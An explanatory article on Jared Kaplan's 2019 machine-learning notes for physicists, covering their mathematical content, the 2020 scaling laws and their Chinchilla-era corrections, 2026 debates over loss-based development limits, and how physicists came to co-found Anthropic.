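# Jared Kaplan's machine learning notes for physicists, and the route from physics into AI safety

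## What are Kaplan's notes, and what do they teach a physicist?

*Notes on Contemporary Machine Learning for Physicists* is a set of lecture notes that Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, released in 2019. Until then he had worked mostly on quantum gravity and conformal field theory, the study of quantum systems that look the same at every scale. He joined the AI company OpenAI the same year and later co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where he is chief science officer. The notes are for readers who share his background in physics and mathematics but have little experience with machine learning, the field that builds programs by fitting them to data.

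The following description of the notes' contents is second-hand, based on a November 2025 summary by a physics-trained reader who was impressed by the notes. The worked examples are not Kaplan's.

### Curve fitting with very many parameters

Kaplan presents machine learning as a branch of statistics. He tells readers who get lost in the jargon to remember that machine learning is just "curve fitting, or 'regression', with a very, very large number of parameters". Anyone who has fitted a straight line to laboratory data has done the same thing with two parameters, a slope and an intercept. In machine learning, the data have many dimensions (a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers), and the function that fits them is usually far from a straight line.

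The function is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple operations with many adjustable numbers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b is a vector, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without σ, the layers would combine into a single linear layer. The entries of W and b are the parameters, and N is the number of parameters in the network. A small network that takes 784 pixels through one layer of 100 units to 10 outputs, one per digit, has N = 79,510.

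A result called the universal approximation theorem says that for any continuous function, some neural network comes as close to it as one likes. The theorem promises only that suitable parameters exist. Finding them is the job of training, which needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the parameters a little in the downhill direction:

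θ_new = θ − η · dL/dθ

where θ is the parameter, L the loss and η the step size.

Take the model y = θx and the two data points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses:

L(θ) = ½[(2 − θ)² + (4 − 2θ)²] = 2.5(2 − θ)²

Its derivative is −5(2 − θ). Starting from θ = 0 with step size 0.1, gradient descent goes as follows.

| Step | θ | Derivative | Loss |
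|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.625 |

Each step halves the distance to the right answer, θ = 2, and so divides the loss by four. More generally, a step of size η multiplies the distance by 1 − 5η, so η = 0.2 reaches the answer in one step, while anything above 0.4 overshoots by more each time. The same rule applies to a network with a billion parameters, but with a billion partial derivatives. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first.

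### Three kinds of learning

Kaplan sorts the field's tasks into unsupervised, supervised and reinforcement learning.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, and the model learns to predict the answer from the example. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference work for particle physicists, gives the example of a detector whose energy deposits come from either electrons or protons. Nobody can write down the probability of a given pattern of deposits, but a simulator can produce as many labelled examples as needed, and a network can fit them. The next step is to test the network on examples it has not seen. A much higher loss on those than on the training data is a sign of overfitting, which means the network has learned random quirks of the training data along with the pattern.

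They also warn in their chapter that a classifier's probabilities depend on the proportions of its training set, which matters to anyone searching for rare events. Suppose half the training examples are signal, and the network gives an event a 90% chance of being signal. If only one event in a thousand is signal in the real data, Bayes' theorem lowers that 90% to just under 1%.

Unsupervised learning finds structure in data without labels. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the directions along which the data vary most. Another method, t-SNE, plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near, though the distances between separate clusters in the plot mean little. Generative models learn the distribution of the data, so they can produce new samples from it. One type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses each data point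 into a distribution over a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the point from those numbers. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers into new data.

Language models don't fit neatly into this scheme. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, so every example has a right answer, but that answer comes from the text itself and not from a human labeler. Duarte and colleagues give this its own heading, self-supervised learning.

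In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. The environment is a probability distribution P(s′, r | s, a) over the next state s′ and the reward r, given the current state s and the action a. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is a distribution over actions. Some methods adjust the policy directly to make actions that turned out well more likely. Others learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state or an action, and then pick actions with high value. Credit assignment is a problem for both, because it is hard to tell which actions led to an outcome, such as which move was the mistake in a chess game lost in sixty moves.

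### The four mathematical tools

The notes use probability, statistics, information theory and optimization at about the level of an advanced undergraduate. A physicist will have met most of this mathematics, often under other names.

All three kinds of learning are easiest to state in terms of probability, as the formulas for the environment and the policy show. Statistics explains where loss functions come from. *Machine Learning for Physicists*, Miyamoto's (2026) class notes from New York University, gives the standard derivation for squared error. If each measurement is the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise with unit variance, y = f(x) + ε, then the logarithm of the probability of the data is −½ Σ(y − f(x))² plus a constant, so the parameters that make the data most probable are the ones that minimize the sum of squared errors. This justification for least-squares fitting, familiar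 from first-year labs, depends on the noise being Gaussian. Squared error still has a clear meaning when it isn't, because, as Duarte and colleagues point out, the function that minimizes squared error on average is the mean of y given x.

Information theory supplies a way to measure how far a model's distribution q is from the true distribution p. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

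KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Let p be a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and let the model believe in a heavily biased one, q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. (Swapping p and q gives 0.37, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense.)

In practice nobody knows p, and what one can compute is the average log-loss, −Σ p ln q, by averaging −ln q over samples. For the coin it is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 ≈ 1.20. The two quantities differ by the entropy of the true distribution, −Σ p ln p, which for a fair coin is ln 2 ≈ 0.69:

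average log-loss = entropy + KL divergence, or 1.20 = 0.69 + 0.51

Language models train on the log-loss. Since the entropy does not depend on the model, lowering the log-loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. No model, however large, can have a log-loss below the entropy.

Theory helps least with the last tool, optimization. The loss in the line-fitting example is a parabola, and the formula θ = Σxy/Σx² = 10/5 = 2 gives its one minimum without gradient descent. Mathematicians call such bowl-shaped problems convex and understand them well. Neural networks are not convex, as an example with two parameters shows. If we replace θ with a product, y = a·b·x, we get a network of two layers with one parameter each, and the loss becomes 2.5(2 − ab)². Both (a, b) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2) fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 10. Both derivatives are zero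 there, so gradient descent started at the origin would never move. This is one reason practitioners start from random parameters.

### Normalization and the main architectures

Deep networks train badly when the numbers passing from layer to layer become very large or very small, because the gradients then become very large or very small too. The notes cover two remedies, batch normalization and layer normalization, which both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Batch normalization computes these for each feature across the examples in a batch, while layer normalization computes them for each example across its features. With two examples, (1, 3) and (5, 7), batch normalization gives (−1, −1) and (1, 1), while layer normalization gives (−1, 1) for both. Layer normalization has the practical advantage that the result for one example does not depend on the others in the batch.

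Kaplan also briefly discusses three architectures, or ways of connecting the layers. One is the convolutional network, which slides a small filter across an image. A three-by-three filter uses the same nine weights at every position, which saves many parameters by building in translation invariance, a symmetry physicists know well.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates at each step: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). The network can use information from early in the sequence only if every update since then has preserved it.

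The transformer, introduced in 2017 and still fairly new when Kaplan wrote, removes that bottleneck with a mechanism called attention. The network computes a score s_ij for every pair of positions i and j, then turns the scores into weights exp(s_ij)/Σ_k exp(s_ik). The new value at position i is the weighted sum of the values at all positions j. The weights have the form of a Boltzmann distribution, with −s in place of energy over temperature. Information can now travel between any two positions in one step, but the network has to compute a score for every pair. Almost all of today's large language models are transformers.

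### The longer review by Mehta and colleagues

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (Mehta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers much of the same ground as Kaplan's notes in a 124-page review. It grew out of a 2016 graduate course at Boston University and requires more physics than Kaplan's notes seem to, including partition functions, variational methods and Monte Carlo simulation. It also makes heavy use of statistical mechanics, with long chapters on mean-field theory and on models that assign an energy to each configuration.

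It is also much more of a practical manual. It comes with Python notebooks and uses three datasets throughout: five million simulated proton collisions, 70,000 handwritten digits, and 10,000 states of the Ising model, the standard toy model of a magnet, on a 40 by 40 lattice. The Ising results show what a fit can capture and what it can miss. When Mehta and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the lattice states, one of its two internal numbers turned out to be the magnetization, the quantity a physicist would have chosen. But the new states it generated were mostly speckle, without the large patches that real magnets show near the critical temperature.

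The review's omissions matter more for someone heading towards AI research. Mehta and colleagues chose to omit reinforcement learning and did not cover sequential data, so they mention recurrent networks only in the outlook. Kaplan's shorter text covers both, as well as transformers. Language models and their training methods came from these parts of the 2019 field, so the notes have aged better in this respect, even though they treat architectures briefly.

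The review also avoids the term "artificial intelligence" as hype. It describes the methods as best suited to narrow prediction, modelling probability distributions, and tasks with clear rules. That judgement is now out of date, since systems can write software and prove theorems. The observation that a physics-style theory of deep learning "remains elusive" has held up better.

### Who has used the notes

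The clearest case of physicists using the notes is a study group at DESY, the German particle physics laboratory. The group planned to "mainly follow" Kaplan's lectures, with the Mehta review as a second text, and to add papers on information theory and on the renormalization group in neural networks. The group's page records eleven past events, but it is unclear how many people took part or what they did afterwards.

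The notes appeared later at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and in a smaller role. Shiu (2021) listed the Mehta review but not Kaplan's notes among the references for *PHY 835*, a course on machine learning in fundamental physics. By January 2025, *Physics 361* included both among several supplements to its lectures (Münchmeyer, 2025). Such a listing is weak evidence that students read the notes.

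Tankut Can, who teaches a course on deep learning theory and language models at Emory University, sends students to the Mehta notebooks for practice. Kaplan is on the course's reading list for his research, and his 2020 paper on scaling laws is required reading. Across these four cases, the Mehta review is the more widely used introduction, but the sample is small and doesn't cover people who read the notes on their own.

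### What a 2019 text lacks

The basics in the notes, such as gradient descent, log-loss and attention, have not changed since 2019. But a reader who stopped there would miss most of what the field now works on. Scaling laws, the empirical formulas for how loss falls as parameters, data and computation grow, came in 2020, with Kaplan as a lead author. Mehta and colleagues had already attributed the success of neural networks partly to their ability to exploit large datasets and scale up, but without such formulas nobody could say how much better a larger model would be.

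Training from human feedback is another gap. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Researchers had tried versions of this before 2019, but it became a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant only in the years after. The Emory list has a separate heading for the method and includes a paper on its fundamental limitations.

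UW-Madison's *Teaching* page gives an idea of how much a physics course now has to add to Kaplan's notes. The 2025 edition of Physics 361 spends six of its 27 sessions on transformers, large language models, reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step before they answer. Agents have also appeared since Kaplan wrote the notes. In these systems, a language model carries out a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Kaplan's chapter on reinforcement learning still supplies the vocabulary for them, including the credit assignment problem, which gets harder as tasks get longer.

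Interpretability is the study of what computations a trained network performs. Much of the recent work tries to break a network's internal activity into parts a person can understand, for example by writing it as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. The *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a call for research projects, describes the success of these methods so far as mixed, attributes this to their weak theoretical foundations, and asks whether physicists can supply better ones.

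## What did physics contribute to the discovery of scaling laws?

Kaplan says physics gave him a way of asking questions but very little technique. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk at a school for startup founders, Kaplan (2025) traced the scaling laws to "the dumbest possible question". In the 2010s people often said that big data mattered, and many researchers had noticed that larger models did better. Kaplan wanted to know how much data, and how much better. When AI researchers told him that learning converges exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

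The line-fitting example in the previous section converged exponentially. Every step halved the distance to the answer, so ten more steps would always cut it about a thousandfold. Under a power law, by contrast, the loss falls by a fixed fraction each time the resource doubles, so each improvement costs whoever is paying for the model twice as much as the one before.

Kaplan added that he was not "literally applying quantum field theory to AI". The one technique he mentioned was treating a network's matrices as very large, an approximation that physicists and mathematicians already knew. The 2020 paper supports his recollection, which would be weak evidence by itself because it came more than five years later.

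### The 2020 measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from 20 million web pages. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team also varied the shape of the networks while holding their size fixed, which made surprisingly little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

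Size made a large and regular difference. When only one resource was scarce, the loss L, in nats per token, followed a power law in that resource:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The third formula applies when the model is the best size for the compute used.

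The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84, a 16% reduction. Halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000, times as many parameters.

| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
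| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Improving a model this way takes large increases in scale. But the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude and showed no sign of deviating at the upper end, so a laboratory could train small models and extend the trend to estimate how well a much larger one would perform.

The paper reads like the work of physicists in how it arrives at a formula for the case where parameters and data are both limited:

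L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N_c and D_c are the large constants in the first two laws, and α_N and α_D are the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues chose this form by setting three requirements. A change of vocabulary may only rescale the loss. With unlimited data the formula must turn into the law for parameters, and with unlimited parameters into the law for data. And for large D it must expand in whole powers of 1/D, because overfitting comes from the noise in a finite sample, whose variance falls as 1/D. Guessing an equation from its limits and rescalings, before any theory exists, is ordinary practice in physics. They conceded that the third requirement had much weaker support than the other two, and that the best argument for the formula was that it fitted. (It fitted badly for the very smallest datasets.)

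*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compares its results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas almost regardless of what its molecules are. In Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023), Kaplan explained the similarity by saying that networks and datasets are so big that something like the law of large numbers makes the outcome predictable. The comparison is only an analogy, since nothing in the 2020 paper follows from thermodynamics. The first caveat the paper lists is that there was no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws.

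### The Chinchilla correction

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four for backpropagation, so C ≈ 6ND. A fixed amount of compute can go to a larger model or to more data. In the 2020 fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd next to the exponents in the table, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The reasoning was that a larger model learns more from each token and reaches a given loss in fewer steps.

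The advice was influential. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that GPT-3 and Gopher had far too little data for their size. They used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At 0.50, ten times the compute calls for a model 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as many tokens.

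Their third method starts from a different formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest possible loss. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training. If we substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, we get αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the two penalties have a fixed ratio at the best model size. N^α is then proportional to D^β, and since ND is proportional to C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With the fitted values α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, the exponent is 0.46.

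To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Putting both models into the fitted formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
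| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |

Gopher had far more to gain from extra data than from extra size. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, which was more than seven points above Gopher, and it was cheaper to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but that ratio only minimizes loss for a given training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model has reason to make it smaller than the ratio suggests and train it for longer.

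The 2020 paper contained a hint of the problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. If data grows only as C^0.27, the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and at a loss of 1.7 nats, which they conjectured might be roughly the entropy of language. Gopher's training run used about 6,700 petaflop-days. If data grows as C^0.5 instead, the 2020 law for data gives a loss that falls as C^−0.048, close to the C^−0.050 of the law for compute, and the contradiction almost disappears. The 1.7 is very close to the E that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted, though some of that agreement is probably luck, since the two teams used different text and different tokens.

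Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two studies to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during training. The 2020 team had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. Two later groups tested this explanation and found that it explains little of the disagreement.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. The 2020 team had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. These hardly matter in a large model, but they make up half the total in a model with around 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the growth from small to large looks too steep. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to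 the model sizes used in 2020, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all the parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the original experiment and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. Counting the compute of the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71. They then shortened the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 runs had used a fixed warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was longer than the best total length of training. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57.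 Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size, with no learning-rate decay, gave 0.50.

The two explanations overlap, since the 2020 models used the same weights for the embedding table and the last layer, but they give different weight to each cause. This is partly because they start from different figures. The raw exponent in 2020 was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues changed to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure, so the correction had already partly dealt with one of the problems on Porian's list.

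The 2020 team left embeddings out of its parameter counts because doing so merged the separate curves for networks of different depths into one. Looking for a variable that makes scattered data fall on a single line is typical of physicists and usually a good idea. Here it produced a cleaner plot but also contributed to a wrong exponent, which the field followed for two years.

Hoffmann's numbers also needed correction. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the confidence intervals, and its refitted constants moved the third exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to the other two. The power laws themselves held through these revisions, but the advice on how to allocate compute changed.

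### Power laws before 2020

The strongest evidence against a special role for physics is that others had already found power laws. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, citing work from 2001 on performance and dataset size and listing a study by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, among those closest to their own. That study's title, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, gave the main finding in 2017, more than two years before the OpenAI paper.

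The Baidu team may have been closer to right than Kaplan and colleagues about how fast data should grow with model size (N). The Baidu team found that data should grow faster than model size, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it could grow more slowly, as N^0.74, without overfitting. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in proportion, which falls between the other results, though the three studies did not ask exactly the same question.

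Discovering that loss follows a power law did not require a physicist. The 2020 paper added a much wider range of sizes, a law for compute, a single formula for parameters and data together, and a rule for dividing a compute budget. The rule's exponent was wrong, but it was the right kind of rule to look for. Kaplan's questions lead naturally to all of these, but an engineer could have asked them too, and it would be hard to show that his training in physics made the difference. It may have given him confidence that the trend would continue. He said in the 2025 talk that once a trend holds over many orders of magnitude, one expects it to go on for a long time.

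### Physics techniques in the later theory

Techniques that physicists would recognize came in later, when Kaplan and others tried to explain why the laws hold. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the exponent depends on how many independent ways the data can vary. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but only the angle changes between them, so they lie on a one-dimensional curve. The general term for such a curve or surface is a manifold, and d is its dimension.

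Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes of side s, so that N = s^−d, and fits a linear function inside each. A smooth function differs from its linear approximation by about s², so the squared error is about s⁴, or N^(−4/d). Networks that use the non-linearity from the previous section, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are linear in pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan predicted a scaling exponent of about 4/d. With d = 2, four times as many parameters halve s and divide the loss by 16. With d = 50, the same reduction takes 2⁵⁰ times as many parameters, about a quadrillion. This would explain why the curves for language are so shallow and go on for so long, and why the architecture hardly affects the exponent, since the dimension depends mostly on the data and the task.

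Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea on artificial data from random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to copy the teachers, measured the exponent, and separately estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the students. The exponents were almost exactly what the estimates of d predicted. For language, the exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the estimate from GPT-type models was at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, which says only that the exponent should be 4/d or larger, but such a loose prediction is a weak test. The toy argument also owes more to the classical mathematics of approximation than to physics, though Sharma and Kaplan connect d to the fractal dimension, which physicists use often.

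*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which Kaplan and Sharma wrote with three researchers at Google, uses the large-matrix approximation that Kaplan mentioned. It distinguishes two reasons why loss falls. If the model's size is fixed and the amount of data, D, grows without limit, the loss approaches a floor. The gap above that floor comes from the randomness of a finite sample and shrinks as 1/D, so ten times the data removes 90% of it, whatever the data are. Kaplan and his coauthors call this variance-limited scaling. The same argument works when the data is fixed and the model grows, by expanding around a network of infinite width, much as physicists expand around a system they can solve exactly.

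In resolution-limited scaling, the resource that grows is the bottleneck, and the loss falls as the model resolves finer detail on the data manifold. The exponents are small and depend on the data, as in the 2020 measurements. Each of the two mechanisms can apply to either of the two resources, which gives four regimes, and Bahri and colleagues found all four in experiments. For very wide networks, they also derived the resolution-limited exponents from the spectrum of a matrix of the network's similarity scores for each pair of examples.

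*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) draws more on physics, applying renormalization, a method from field theory, to linear models. It also objects to dividing scaling into separate regimes, because in any given setting the bottleneck resource has the data-dependent exponent and the others have the simple one. None of this work amounts to the "statistical mechanics" that Kaplan and colleagues hoped someone would find beneath their results. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three competing explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is still unclear how the theories apply to real language models.

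### Loss and capability in 2026

The 2020 laws predict loss, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, an idea they summed up with a physicist's slogan, "more is different". The relation between loss and ability became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.92 nats gives a perplexity of 6.8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

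Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. He found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets them out. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the loss by altering the training setup or the format of the test. A limit based on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

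The examples for the first drawback are striking. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. The OpenAI models are further apart:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored lower than o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Each company measures loss on its own code, so we can compare only the trends between companies, not the values. Reinforcement learning also has regularities. In the 2025 talk, Kaplan praised Andy Jones, who worked alone with perhaps a single graphics processor, for finding straight lines when he plotted skill at the board game Hex against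 compute.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast over time as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, and also that nobody knows the floor on perplexity. Estimates of that floor differ even when they use the same data. The original fit to Hoffmann's data gives an entropy of 1.69 nats per token, while the refit gives 1.82.

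A scaling law also holds only for a given way of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute or better algorithms could cause this. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 paper with Kaplan, credited algorithms with much of Anthropic's recent gains. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

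A better algorithm shifts the scaling line without changing its slope if it saves the same share of compute at every scale, and makes the line steeper if it saves more at larger scales. Kaplan called a steeper line the "holy grail" in 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate a method that is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. Over that range, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would have the same effect as a 360,000-fold increase without the method, and an exponent of 0.050 would become about 0.056. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish measurements that would show how their real algorithms behave.

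## How did physicists come to be among Anthropic's founders, and did the notes play a part?

Kaplan came to AI through friends, several of whom later founded Anthropic with him. No known evidence shows that his notes brought anyone into the company.

### Kaplan's route out of physics

Kaplan's mother wrote science fiction, and he took up physics to find out whether anyone could build a faster-than-light drive. He studied physics and mathematics at Stanford and finished his doctorate at Harvard in 2009 under Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading particle theorist. After a postdoctoral position at Stanford and its accelerator laboratory, he became a professor at Johns Hopkins in 2012.

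In the 2025 talk, Kaplan said that he had moved between collider physics, cosmology and string theory and become "a little bit frustrated, a little bit bored" with the pace of progress. His friends kept telling him that AI was becoming important, but he didn't believe them. People had worked on it for 50 years, and the methods he had heard of as a student did not excite him. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic recorded among its founders, he said only that he got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, recalled that he never made Kaplan an explicit pitch but kept showing him results from AI models and pointing out how general they were, until Kaplan agreed.

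Kaplan had been interested in AI for several years before he joined OpenAI in 2019. Open Philanthropy funds work on AI risk, and its *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016) records him discussing with the foundation's head how to interest physicists in the subject. Wolchover's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026) reports that he moved because AI seemed likely to progress faster than almost any field in the history of science, so "it seemed obvious that I should work on it". It had not seemed obvious to him ten years earlier. Most physicists with the same complaints about their field stayed in it, but Kaplan had a close friend who already worked in AI and was patient with him.

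Open Philanthropy also recommended a $55,000 grant to Johns Hopkins for "initial research" by Kaplan and another professor, Brice Ménard, on the principles behind neural network training and performance. The foundation classed the research as work on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant description is undated, so it is unclear whether the money came before or after Kaplan started at OpenAI. Either way, the grant was too small to fund a change of career.

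### The seven founders

Seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic in early 2021, and all seven were still leading it when it went public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026).

| Founder | Background | Route into AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Doctorate in theoretical physics, Harvard | OpenAI, 2019 |
| Sam McCandlish | Doctorate in theoretical physics, Stanford | OpenAI, 2018 |
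| Dario Amodei | Degree in physics, doctorate in biophysics, Princeton | Baidu, Google Brain, OpenAI |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability research | Google Brain, OpenAI |
| Tom Brown | Engineering at start-ups | OpenAI, Google Brain, OpenAI again |
| Jack Clark | Journalism | OpenAI, 2016 |
| Daniela Amodei | International development, politics, the payments company Stripe | OpenAI |

Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, counts three founders with doctorates and one former journalist. All three doctorates are in physics, if one is generous about Dario Amodei's. The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) describes him as a physics doctoral student, while he usually says he went to graduate school in neuroscience, because a brain was the closest thing to an intelligence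 that he could study. (McCandlish's details come from NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*, a weaker source than the others.)

Anjney Midha, an investor Amodei approached when starting the company, gave a higher count in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), saying that four of the first seven founders had physics backgrounds. Amodei did not correct him but spoke only of "several", and it is hard to say who the fourth would be.

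Physics was one of several ways these people knew each other. Kaplan and Dario Amodei both held Hertz Fellowships, which support doctoral students, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. The journalist Karen Hao describes them as close friends from graduate school who had once been roommates. Olah met both men when he was 19 and they were postdocs, and he later sat next to Amodei at Google Brain. Kaplan thinks he helped recruit McCandlish. The other links had nothing to do with physics. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had worked for Greg Brockman at Stripe, and she introduced him to Dario when Brockman was starting OpenAI.

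The group formed at OpenAI through work on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3. Four of the seven (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper. By Hao's account, Amodei first raised the idea of leaving with Kaplan. The group had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, and the scaling laws gave them a reason to hurry, since rising training costs would make it harder for a new company to catch up. Amodei told Midha that they would need about $500 million.

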